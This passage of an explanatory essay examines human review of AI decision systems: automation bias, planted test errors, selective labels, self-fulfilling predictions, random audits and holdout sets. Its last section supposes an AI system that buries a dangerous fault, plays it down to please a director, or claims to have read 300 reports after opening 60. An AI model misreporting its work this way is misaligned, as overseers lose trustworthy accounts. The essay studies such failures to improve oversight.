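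Nobody randomly assigned doctors to be exposed to AI, so something else may have caused the fall. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the later period, up from 795 in the earlier one, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they took more patients from the waiting list. Busier doctors may have spent less time on each patient. The study has no data on how long they spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of their searching. Zhou adds that the patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for, and that it is unclear whether the later patients examined without AI were chosen at random.

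The details also leave room for doubt. Most of the fall came from the five female doctors, whose rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. The two centres with the highest starting rates had the largest falls, as would be expected if their earlier rates had been high by chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination did not change.

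A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), followed one hospital for three years after it had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Among 4,712 patients matched for similar characteristics, detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the hospital had AI improved. This study is longer and larger than the Polish one, but it is also observational and covers a single hospital.

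In both studies, the doctors kept doing about half of their examinations without AI, so neither study shows what happens to doctors who always use it. Those doctors would be the most likely to lose skill. The Polish result is best treated as a reason to run a trial in which centres introduce AI at randomly chosen times.

### The Patriot missile system

Even a skilled reviewer can do little if her work gives her no chance to use her skill. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines the US Army's Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three crew members. Patriot tracks objects by radar and classifies them as friendly, unknown or hostile. In automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it, while in semi-automatic mode it selects and ranks targets and a person must order the shot.

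In some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, so a human was formally in the loop, but that person confirmed an attack on a target the system had misidentified. The Army had made automatic mode the default because an incoming ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. It trained its crews with "rote drills" rather than in judgement, and the crews had learned to trust Patriot after its successes in the 1991 Gulf War. An official review in 2005 also criticised the displays and software as badly suited to the mission.

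Whether people notice an AI's error depends partly on what the interface leaves them to do. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research showing that automation bias tends to grow when a system recommends a specific action instead of helping with the analysis. A Patriot operator saw a target already labelled hostile and had only seconds to object, which left him no time to look for a reason to do so.

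The US Navy has a similar system, Aegis, but runs it differently. Several qualified sailors help identify each radar contact, and a training manual warns them that the equipment for telling friend from foe may be faulty. Yet in 1988 an Aegis ship, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. The system had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing. The crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported a military aircraft descending.

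The Patriot crews accepted a wrong output, while the *Vincennes* crew missed a correct one. These accidents show that both policies can fail under extreme time pressure, but a few cases from different wars can't show which is safer. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if an operator's workload leaves her no reasonable chance to check, her error is due to the organisation's misuse of the system, not automation bias. Training her to be more sceptical would then be pointless, and the remedy would be to give her fewer decisions or more time for each.

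### Recording one's own judgement first

A reviewer who writes down her own answer before seeing the AI's has to examine the case, and the AI can't steer what she looks for. If the two answers differ, the disagreement stays on record even if she changes her mind.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), gave 70 doctors written cases. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and the other saw it afterwards. A version of GPT-4 then compared the two analyses, listed where they agreed and disagreed, and criticised each diagnosis.

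Doctors scored 85% when the AI answered first, 82% when they answered first, and 75% when they used only ordinary sources. The 3-point difference could be chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher. Having doctors answer first therefore didn't improve their accuracy, and may have reduced it.

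That isn't surprising, because the AI alone scored 87% and the doctors gained by following it. The trial had no planted errors, so it could not show whether answering first helps people catch a bad recommendation. Among the doctors who answered first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI but fell in 12, which hints at the danger of bad recommendations.

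The AI's answers also depended on whether the doctor or the AI went first. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, and 3% of the time when the AI had. The doctor's diagnoses seem to have influenced the AI's supposedly independent opinion. A hospital could prevent this by having the system store its own analysis before it receives the doctor's.

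Answering first took about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half among doctors who followed the instructions. For a reviewer with 60 cases a day, that adds at least an hour of work each day.

### Prompts, warnings and reasons against the advice

A less demanding approach is to interrupt the reviewer only at the point of decision. Jovchevski and colleagues recommend *reflection machines*, which prompt users to think again about a decision, and *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt the system's output. A reflection machine might prompt a loan officer to consider which fact in the file would change her mind. A defeater might be that the model was trained on few applicants with seasonal jobs. Jovchevski and colleagues expect both to reduce automation bias, but this is a proposal, not an experimental result.

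Defeaters differ from the explanations many AI systems already give, which usually support the output. These explanations don't reliably help people spot errors and can increase their trust in wrong answers. Spatola cites a Stanford analysis that found explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when checking the explanation is easier than doing the task and people have a reason to check. A defeater has to meet the same conditions. If the officer has to spend ten minutes finding out whether a doubt is justified, she may ignore it.

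The evidence for warnings is better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training judged six cases using recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

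The rating for each case was the average from three language models of different families, so the doctors got a warning only if those models detected the error. Errors that a researcher inserted are probably easier to detect than ChatGPT's own, since the other models may have learned to make the same mistakes as ChatGPT. The trial also gave both cues together, so it can't show whether the general accuracy figure had any effect.

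Other experiments suggest that knowing an AI's accuracy can help. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people read transcripts from a game show and tried to tell who was lying. When they didn't know how accurate a poor AI adviser was, they did worse with it than they would have alone. Their performance recovered when they learned its accuracy. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports from three experiments in a medical setting that warnings can also make people less likely to adopt an AI system's bias.

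A warning takes the reviewer a few seconds to read, but whoever writes it has to know the system's true accuracy, ideally for each kind of case. The radiologist in the earlier example would gain most from separate figures for wrists and spines, because a single average would hide the difference between them.

### Learning from outcomes

The radiologist could also learn the difference herself if she found out afterwards who had been right, but researchers have rarely given people this feedback. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the studies behind Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis. Only 10 of the 74 studies had any condition with outcome feedback. A typical experiment had one session of 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct.

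Berger and colleagues used the same measure, Hedges' g, where a negative number means that the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. When people got explanations without outcome feedback, g was −0.31 (95% credible interval −0.48 to −0.11). When they got both, it was +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48). Among studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. One plausible reading is that explanations help only after people have learned which kinds accompany wrong answers.

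The positive estimate is based on only 24 effect sizes, and the true effect could be zero. None of the studies randomly varied whether people received feedback, so the studies that gave it may differ in other ways from those that didn't. Still, the result weakens the case against human review, because that case relies heavily on experiments in which nobody could learn.

Feedback is easy to provide when the correct answer arrives anyway, as when a laboratory examines a growth that a doctor has removed. It works badly when the answer is late, noisy or missing, as when a lender refuses a loan and so never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it.

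### Planted test errors

Errors become harder to find as a system improves. Suppose a file takes five minutes to check and the system errs in 4 of every 1,000. A reviewer who never misses anything finds an error about every 21 hours of work, or every 83 hours if the system improves to 1 error in 1,000. Employers therefore have to spend more to keep people attentive as failures become rarer, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

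Airports have the same problem, because almost no bag contains a bomb. They address it with *threat image projection*, in which software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag. The screener learns at once whether she caught or missed the test image, and her supervisors can measure her detection rate. An operator could similarly insert errors into a few of an AI system's outputs before they reach the reviewer. The reviewer would then see errors often enough to expect them, and would get immediate feedback even where real outcomes take years.

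Planted errors also help to estimate how many of the system's errors get through, which the agreement rate could not do. Suppose an operator plants 100 errors in a quarter's files, and reviewers catch 44 of them, the same share as in *EduPanel*, along with 22 real errors. If real errors are equally hard to spot, there were about 22 / 0.44 = 50 of them, and 28 got through. With only 100 planted errors, the catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 54%, which puts the number of real errors between about 41 and 65.

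The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones. An operator can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of, and these may be easier to spot than the real ones, which would make the estimate too low. Reviewers also spend time on cases that aren't real, and the operator must make sure that no planted error leads to a real refusal or a wrong diagnosis.

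### What has been tried in real work

Of these aids, planted tests have the longest record in routine work. But that record comes from airport screeners, who search the images themselves, so success there doesn't show that the method works for people who check an AI system's conclusions. Outcome feedback is also routine in some hospitals. Zhou's unit tracks each doctor's adenoma detection rate and withdrawal time and helps those with low rates to improve, but it has not tested whether this protects against AI errors.

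Car makers have tried alerts on a large scale. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million vehicles and updated their software to give more prominent warnings to drivers who stop paying attention while using its driver-assistance system. The recall did not require drivers to have any training, and they could turn off some of the safety features. Four months later, the US road safety regulator opened a new investigation that also covered the update. In late 2024, Kahn and colleagues considered the update's effect still unclear.

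The evidence for answering first and for the traffic-light warning comes from doctors who worked on written cases and had no patients waiting. Everett and colleagues regard their results as a source of hypotheses for clinical studies.

### A trial that could settle much of the dispute

Supporters and critics of human review could test their claims in a working office, such as an agency that uses AI to flag possible benefit fraud. The agency would store the system's output on every case before anyone saw it, then randomly assign caseworkers to two kinds of review. One group would work as usual, with the output on the screen and the normal quota. The other would have more time, record their own judgement before seeing the output, see planted errors and learn the results of later checks.

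The trial should last at least a year, because attention and skill may fade slowly. Investigators would fully check every override and a random sample of the agreements, without knowing which decisions came from the system and which from a caseworker. All the caseworkers would also decide some cases without the system, which would reveal any loss of skill.

The stored outputs show what would have happened without review, so each override counts as either a correction or a new error. If 120 of 200 overrides were corrections, the agency could be fairly confident that review improved accuracy, since the true share would probably lie between 53% and 67%. Comparing the two groups requires more cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the final error rate from 4% under ordinary review to 3% under improved review, investigators would need about 5,300 fully checked cases from each group,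 and more if some caseworkers are much better than others.

If, after a year, the ordinary caseworkers still corrected clearly more errors than they introduced, Green's claim that people cannot do this job would not hold for that task. If even the well-supported group introduced as many errors as it corrected, defenders of review would have to justify it on grounds of responsibility and the right to be heard. The trial could not test Green's other claim, that having reviewers encourages agencies to adopt worse systems. Researchers would have to test that by comparing agencies that can cite human review as a safeguard with agencies that can't.

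On present evidence, the most likely result seems to be that ordinary review fails and the improved kind works. Critics would then have to accept that people can catch the system's errors, and defenders would have to accept that an agency has no right to call its reviewers a safeguard if it won't pay for the extra time that improved review takes.

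## Whether outcomes still reveal errors once AI advice is followed

An error that a reviewer misses may do little lasting harm if the outcome soon exposes it. An outcome reliably exposes errors when someone observes it regardless of the advice, and when following the advice doesn't change the outcome. Weather forecasts meet both conditions, because people see whether it rains either way and taking an umbrella doesn't affect the weather, but many AI-assisted decisions don't.

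### Errors that leave no record

Suppose an insurer uses an AI system to screen 10,000 claims for fraud. The system flags 1,000 for inspection and clears the rest, which the insurer pays without further review.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and inspected | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Cleared and paid | 270 | 8,730 | 9,000 |

The insurer never learns how many claims in the second row were fraudulent. Its log shows 600 frauds, all flagged, but the system missed another 270, or 31% of the 870 total.

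The log does show the 400 honest customers who were inspected unnecessarily. A manager who sees many false alarms and no misses will probably raise the threshold for flagging a claim. Suppose the system now flags 500 claims, of which 400 are fraudulent. The share of inspections that find fraud rises from 60% to 80%, which looks like progress, but the system now misses 470 frauds, or 54% of the total.

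These are selective labels, a problem older than AI. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised it for machine learning in 2017, but medical statisticians had long studied a closely related problem called *verification bias*. If only patients with a positive screening test get a definitive examination, nobody finds the patients the test missed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court.

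Deference makes the problem worse. The insurer's staff would log a few of the 270 frauds if they sometimes opened a cleared claim because something about it bothered them, but they log none if they follow the system every time.

Selective labels can also make a good system look bad. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, studied models that flag laboratory tests whose results are so predictable that doctors needn't order them. If doctors skip those tests, only the results that were hard to predict enter the records. Using records from Stanford's hospitals, the researchers simulated how this would affect the *AUC* a monitoring team calculates. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The apparent AUC fell below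 the true one by up to 20%, enough for a hospital to scrap a tool that was working as intended.

In a separate simulation with artificial data, Corbin and colleagues gave a model a true AUC of 0.84. The AUC appeared to be 0.68 when the observed cases were mostly hard and 0.91 when they were mostly easy. No single adjustment would correct both errors, so a hospital has to know which cases are missing from its figures.

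### Predictions that come true because people act on them

Seeing every outcome doesn't guarantee that errors will show if the advice helped to produce those outcomes. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) prove that a model can harm patients and still predict as well as it did before it was used, or better.

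The paper's example is hypothetical but medically realistic. A hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the side effects are severe, it decides to treat only those who are likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it was helping.

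Here is the example with made-up numbers, for 100 patients of each kind:

| | Slow-growing: alive at six months | Fast-growing: alive at six months | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model, everyone treated | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| After the model, only slow-growing treated | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the AUC rises because the two groups now differ more. A monitoring team that looked only at the AUC would report that the model had improved.

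Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model *self-fulfilling* if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and *harmful* if some group of patients does worse than before. In their simulations, some models were both self-fulfilling and harmful under ordinary conditions, without extreme treatment effects. How well a model predicted on historical data made no difference to whether using it would do harm.

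The opposite also happens. If a model identifies people at high risk of a heart attack and doctors prevent many of those attacks, the AUC falls because the model did its job. To interpret a change in AUC, a hospital has to know what the model predicts and whom it treated before:

| Doctors use the model to treat | Before the model | If the AUC rises, the model was | If the AUC falls, the model was |
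|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | They treated nobody | harmful | beneficial |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | They treated everybody | beneficial | harmful |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | They treated nobody | beneficial | harmful |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | They treated everybody | harmful | beneficial |

The table holds only in a simple setting, where the model adds one yes-or-no feature and the hospital previously treated either everybody or nobody. Real hospitals are more complicated, so the table is more useful as a reason not to trust the AUC than as a way to diagnose a particular model.

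*Calibration*, which compares predicted probabilities with actual frequencies, is more informative. The model learned from records in which 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours survived, and only 20% do now, so a calibration check would reveal the change. But in the setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues study, a useful model must also lose some calibration. They prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, either treatment decisions stayed the same or the changes had no effect on patients. If patients do worse than the model predicted, that suggests harm, unless something else at the hospital changed at the same time.

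### Retraining on data the system has shaped

The usual response to poor calibration is to retrain the model on recent data. In the radiotherapy example, the new model would predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and 20% of them would survive. Calibration would be perfect again, which would remove the only warning, and the patients would still not get the treatment that helped them.

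Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this kind of feedback a general theory. A prediction is *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Write θ for the settings of the model and Z for a case, meaning its features together with its outcome. D(θ) is the distribution of cases that results when people act on model θ, and ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's error on a case. The *performative risk* is the average error on the cases that the model itself brings about:

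PR(θ) = E over Z ~ D(θ) of ℓ(Z; θ).

In ordinary machine learning, the distribution is fixed and only the error depends on θ. Here θ appears in both places. Retraining ignores this, because it takes the data that the current model produced and looks for the model with the lowest error on them:

θ_next = the θ that minimises E over Z ~ D(θ_now) of ℓ(Z; θ).

Suppose 10% of a group of borrowers default when they pay a bank's standard interest rate. The bank then starts charging more to borrowers with a higher predicted risk, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the actual default rate. A model trained on the old data predicts that 10% will default, but 15% do. The bank retrains it to predict 15%, and 17.5% default. After several more rounds, the predicted and actual default rates are both about 20%.

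Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*, because retraining it changes nothing. They prove that retraining leads quickly to a stable model if the error measure is well behaved and the population doesn't react too strongly to small changes in the model. If those assumptions fail, retraining may never settle. Engineers might welcome stability because their model stops drifting, even though half of the defaults in this group now come from the higher interest rate. Nothing in the bank's data would reveal this. As *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains, a predictor is stable when nobody can refute its optimality with the data it induces.

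A stable model need not have the lowest performative risk. If the error is the squared gap between prediction and outcome, the stable model scores 0.16. A model that predicted no defaults would score 0.10, even though the lower interest rate would bring defaults back to 10% and make its prediction wrong. Low performative risk isn't a safe goal either, because a bank that predicted certain default and charged rates nobody could pay would have no prediction errors.

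To find out that only 10% would default without the model, the bank needs some borrowers whose interest rate doesn't depend on the model. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the original theory leaves out the case where nobody deploys a model, so it can't define the effect of deploying one.

Selective labels make retraining even riskier. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a deliberately extreme example, which could describe a bank where 90% of applicants are seasonal workers, 10% have permanent jobs, and all would repay. The bank's model is so simple that favouring permanent workers more means scoring seasonal workers lower. If the model starts with even a slight preference for permanent workers, the bank lends only to them. They all repay, and retraining on their loans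 pushes the preference to its maximum. With repayment data on all applicants, one round of retraining would have removed the preference.

### Learning from overrides

If outcomes are unreliable, an organisation might learn from its staff's disagreements with the system instead. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for AI systems that advise on chronic illness. Reviews have found that clinicians override between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, and hospitals usually treat this as a failure. Singh and colleagues think each override contains information, because a trained person looked at a patient and preferred a different action.

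The proposal sorts overrides into five types. The clinician may know something that isn't in the record, disagree on medical grounds, lack time or staff, follow a local protocol, or lack the skill to carry out the advice. The last type can mislead the system. Suppose the system correctly recommends a heart drug, but most of the staff have never prescribed it and refer the patient to a specialist. A system that counted every override equally would learn to stop recommending the drug. The proposal is therefore to estimate each clinician's capability κ, between 0 and 1, and give her choices a weight that rises with it, β₀ + β₁κ.

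Under the proposal, the operator tracks override rates separately for clinicians with high and low capability. When both rates converge on the same low value, Singh and colleagues conclude that the recommendations are good and that the staff can carry them out. But the rates would also converge if everyone stopped judging the recommendations for themselves, for any of the reasons that make reviewers defer. The starting rates below come from an illustration in the paper, and the rest is arithmetic:

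| | Experienced clinicians override | Early-career clinicians override |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 15% | 80% |
| Later, if the advice and the staff's skills have improved | 3% | 4% |
| Later, if nothing has improved but experienced staff accept 80% of the advice unread and early-career staff 95% | 3% | 4% |

The early-career staff's deference might even benefit patients, if they used to reject sound advice because they lacked confidence. The override rates can't show whether it does.

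The capability estimate could make this worse. The proposal gives a clinician a high score if its model of good treatment predicts her choices well. The system recommends whatever that model ranks highest, so a clinician who accepts every recommendation is very easy to predict. She could earn a high score without evaluating the recommendations, and her acceptances would then count for more in training.

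Singh and colleagues recognize much of this danger. They describe a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without evaluating them, so that her acceptances contain almost no information. They expect patient outcomes to reveal the problem eventually, but admit that the system treats her acceptances as informed until enough outcomes arrive. They also describe a "no-self-correction problem". If clinicians habitually refer too few patients to cardiologists, the system learns to suggest fewer referrals. Clinicians can't override suggestions the system never makes, so override rates stay low while patients who need a cardiologist go without one.

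Singh and colleagues' main safeguard is to check the trained model against patient outcomes. They say this requires separating the effect of the treatment from everything else that differs between patients, but they leave that to other methods. They have not yet reported a validation of the proposal. A more direct check would be to have independent specialists judge 200 randomly chosen recommendations without knowing what the clinician decided. Specialists as critical as the experienced staff once were would object to about 30 of them if the advice had not improved, and about 6 if it had.

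### Random audits

The insurer can estimate how many frauds it missed by inspecting a random sample of the claims that the system cleared. If it inspects 600 of the 9,000, it should find about 18 frauds. It can then estimate that 3% of cleared claims are fraudulent, give or take 1.4 percentage points (a 95% margin). This means that between about 150 and 390 frauds got through, or roughly 20% to 40% of all frauds, whereas the log alone suggested that none did.

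The audit is vulnerable to budget cuts because it looks like a waste of inspectors' time. Inspectors find fraud in three out of five flagged claims but in only one of every 33 audited ones. If an inspection costs $100 and an average fraud costs $2,000, the audit costs $60,000 and recovers $36,000. But it also reveals that the insurer is losing about $540,000 to frauds it didn't know about.

Rare errors are harder to measure. If the inspectors found no fraud in 600 cleared claims, the true rate could still be as high as 0.5%, or 45 frauds. To halve the margin of error, the insurer has to audit four times as many claims. It can get a more precise estimate from the same number of audits by checking borderline claims more often than obvious ones, provided that it records each claim's chance of selection and corrects for it.

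The correction is *inverse probability weighting*, which counts each observed case as many times as needed to represent the similar cases that nobody observed:

weight of a case = 1 / probability of observing its outcome.

In the simple audit, every cleared claim has a 1 in 15 chance of selection, so if the inspectors find 18 frauds, the estimated total among cleared claims is 18 × 15 = 270.

An audit can reveal an error only if the outcome already exists. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but are hidden from outcomes that occur only if the decision goes a certain way. Fraud in a claim that nobody inspected is a hidden outcome, so an audit can still find it. A refused loan can be neither repaid nor defaulted on, so the bank would have to lend to a few randomly chosen applicants whom the model rejects to learn whether they repay.

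Corbin and colleagues propose the same approach for the laboratory tests. When the model would normally advise against a test, the software randomly withholds the advice in, say, 5% of cases. The doctor orders the test as planned, and its result counts 20 times. Some doctors will order tests against the advice, but the method excludes those results because the doctors' reasons may not be in the record. In the simulations, the weighted estimates recovered the model's true performance. They became less precise as the software withheld advice less often, because fewer results stood in for all the missing ones.

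### Holdout sets and silent trials

Random audits measure how often the system is wrong, but they don't show what would have happened to people without it. An organisation needs a holdout set to find that out.

*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) discusses QRISK3, a model that British doctors use to predict heart disease. Suppose doctors prescribe statins to anyone whose ten-year risk is above 10%. A group of patients has a risk of 12%, so they get statins, and their risk falls to 9%. A model retrained on their records would predict 9%, so doctors would stop prescribing, and the risk would go back to 12%. If doctors never saw scores for some randomly chosen patients, a model retrained on those patients' records would predict the risk under ordinary care.

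The holdout set shouldn't be larger than necessary, since the people in it go without something useful. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, treat its size as a trade-off and show how to estimate the best size, using a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. In a simplified version, N is the number of patients, n is the number held out, a is the extra harm to each person in the holdout set, and b/n is the harm to each of the others from a score based on only n people. The total harm is

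a × n + (b/n) × (N − n),

which is lowest when n = √(bN/a). With 90,000 patients, a = 0.01 and b = 1, the best size is 3,000, or 3.3% of the patients. The total is then about 59 avoidable cases of illness, compared with 99 if the hospital held out 1,000 people and 108 if it held out 10,000. With four times as many patients, the best holdout set is only twice as large, so a national health service can hold out a much smaller share of its patients than a single hospital can.

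Before anyone uses a system, an organisation can also run a *silent trial*, in which the system makes predictions on live cases but nobody sees them, so they can't influence the outcomes. In *DEPLOYR*, Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023) silently ran 12 models that predict laboratory results at Stanford for five weeks in early 2023. All 12 had a lower AUC on live patients than on historical records, by 1 to 8 percentage points and about 5 on average. For example, the AUC of the model for abnormal sodium levels fell from 0.79 to 0.71. Possible reasons include changes in the patients and information that appears in historical records but isn't available when the prediction is made.

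A silent trial is inexpensive, and patients keep the care they already had. But it tests the system only before anyone acts on its predictions. The radiotherapy model would have passed because it did predict survival. It became harmful only when doctors used it to choose whom to treat.

### What statistics can recover without new data

Organisations would prefer to correct their existing records, since that requires no extra inspections or holdout set. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two conditions for getting a single correct estimate. Among cases with the same recorded information, whether someone observes the outcome must not depend on the outcome. Every kind of case must also have some chance of having its outcome observed, a condition called *overlap*.

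The insurer's records don't meet the second condition because the insurer never inspects a cleared claim. Bail records often don't meet the first condition, since a judge may release one of two men with identical files because his family came to court, and the family's support may also make him more likely to return to court. In such cases, the records can at best narrow the answer to a range.

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) notes another approach, which uses differences between decision-makers. If a court assigns similar defendants to judges at random, a lenient judge will release some whom a strict judge would have jailed, and their behaviour provides outcomes that the strict judge's records lack. This works only if the judges differ. If they all follow the same risk score, none of them will release defendants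 with high scores, so deference removes the variation that statisticians could have used to measure its effects.

Some methods use assumptions to fill in the missing outcomes. An analyst can predict them with a second model, but if that model was trained only on accepted applicants, it may be wrong about the rejected ones. Experts can also guess what would have happened, which may be the only option when doctors have withdrawn life support from a patient they expected not to recover. But the experts may be pessimistic for the same reasons as the doctors, and nobody can check their guesses against what would have happened.

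Valdrighi and colleagues take a more cautious approach. The bank states a range for each rejected applicant's chance of repaying, from l to u, and trains its model against the worst case in that range. For a common type of model, the error from one round of retraining has an upper bound proportional to the share of applicants rejected times the average width u − l. If the bank rejects 40% of applicants and knows nothing about them, each range has a width of 1 and the product is 0.4, but it falls to 0.08 if each range is 0.2 wide. In simulated lending, the method did almost as well as retraining with complete data. But the ranges have to be right, and a bank that has never lent to seasonal workers has little basis for choosing their ranges until it approves a few of them at random.

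### Who should go without the system

The objection that holdout sets withhold a useful tool from patients for the sake of better statistics has little force while nobody knows whether the tool helps. In the radiotherapy example, patients in a holdout set would have been better off. Hospitals routinely test drugs against ordinary care because they don't yet know whether the drugs help. Accurate predictions don't prove that a tool benefits patients, just as a plausible theory doesn't prove that a drug does.

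A holdout set is harder to justify once a system has been shown to help. Chislett and colleagues argue that it can still be justified, because without one the score may get worse for everybody. A hospital can let the model go out of date, retrain it on distorted data, or withhold it from some people as a holdout set, and each choice harms someone. They think the right choice depends on how serious and how immediate the harm is.

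Chislett and colleagues think a holdout set could be acceptable, even without individual consent, for SPARRA, which predicts who in Scotland will need emergency hospital admission within a year. Family doctors see the scores but use them as one consideration among many, and a patient without a score can still get all the same care. But Chislett and colleagues consider a holdout set for the Epic Sepsis Model a gross violation of research ethics. That model warns hospital staff every 15 minutes about patients who may be developing a life-threatening reaction to infection. Withholding the warnings could kill someone within hours, and the patients are too ill to give proper consent.

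Their verdict on the sepsis model assumes that its warnings help. If nobody has shown that they do, a hospital that refuses to test the model may be exposing every patient to a useless or harmful system. The best time for a test is before the hospital adopts the system everywhere. In Wales, researchers evaluated a model for predicting emergency admissions while introducing it at different sites in a random order, so every site eventually got it. Once everyone has the system, a hospital can still compare two versions of it. No patient has to go without the system during that comparison, but it doesn't show whether either version is better than none.

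How the hospital chooses patients for the holdout set also matters. Asking for volunteers respects patients' wishes, but volunteers differ from other patients, so a model trained on them may work poorly for everyone else. Choosing whole clinics at random lets each doctor treat all her patients alike, but makes care unequal between clinics. Chislett and colleagues also warn that using a holdout set without consent could damage trust in the health service. Publishing the policy in advance and letting people opt out would reduce that risk but introduce some bias.

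Random audits also impose burdens, although they withhold nothing. About 582 of the insurer's 600 audited customers are honest and go through an inspection they would have avoided under the system's advice. An insurer can justify this if the inspections are quick and it pays valid claims promptly. A welfare agency whose claimants need the money for rent should pay first and check afterwards.

### Data that would settle the question

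Much of this evidence consists of proofs and simulations, which show that following advice can hide errors, but not how often it does. An organisation could measure this directly by comparing the number of errors that come to light on their own with the number estimated from a random audit.

Suppose tip-offs, complaints and police investigations reveal 27 frauds among the insurer's cleared claims in a year, out of an estimated total of about 270 from the audit. Ordinary channels then expose about a tenth of the frauds the system misses. Several insurers or agencies could calculate this share for a few years, in offices with different levels of deference, to see whether it falls as staff follow the advice more often. Because offices also differ in other ways, the organizations should randomly assign some offices to the kind of improved review that keeps staff judging for themselves.

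For medical systems, the most useful data would come from a *cluster-randomised trial*, which van Amsterdam and colleagues consider the best test of whether a model is safe to deploy. Researchers randomly choose which doctors or clinics get the system, then compare how patients fare in the two groups instead of measuring how well the model predicts. Such trials have to be large. Researchers would need about 13,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in emergency admissions from 10% to 9%, and more if patients at the same clinic resemble one another. They should also continue the trial through at least one round of retraining, since a model can do well at first and get worse when it is retrained on data it has influenced.

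If ordinary channels exposed most errors even where staff nearly always follow the system, deference would be much safer than its critics fear, and occasional audits would be enough. That seems plausible when a laboratory result soon confirms or contradicts a scan. It seems unlikely for cleared claims, refused loans and untreated patients, so an organisation that follows its system closely in these cases should expect to need random checks for as long as it uses the system.

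## Whether AI systems report faithfully what they find and do

A random audit helps only if its results reach someone who can act on them, and an AI system may write the report of those results. Suppose a hospital director asks a system to read 300 incident reports from her staff each week and tell her what matters. It could rank a dangerous fault 140th, too low for her ever to read about it. It could mention the fault but leave out the nurse's remark that it has happened three times. It could play down the fault because the director said she had just bought the machine. Or it could claim to have read all 300 reports after opening only 60.

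A report is faithful if it matches what the files contain and what the system did. It can still be wrong, since the nurse may be mistaken.

### What a ranking leaves at the bottom

An AI system can mislead through how it ranks information, even if it states nothing false. A system that ranks 300 incident reports for a hospital director has to use something it can compute, such as how many reports mention the same problem or how closely each one resembles reports the director opened before. A rare fault that only one nurse describes would score badly on both measures, so a director who reads only the top ten would miss it, even though all 300 reports remain available.

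Language models can introduce errors when they compare texts. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) warns that a model's verdict may depend on the order in which the texts appear, and that the model may favour its own writing. An operator can detect the first problem by repeating the comparison in reverse order.

There is little direct evidence on ranking. Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* (2026) describes the closest available, a month-long test by Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal. Every day he asked seven chatbots for the five most important news events in Québec, in order of importance, with a source for each. They gave him 839 web addresses, of which 311 led to an actual article. The article matched the chatbot's summary in only 142 cases.

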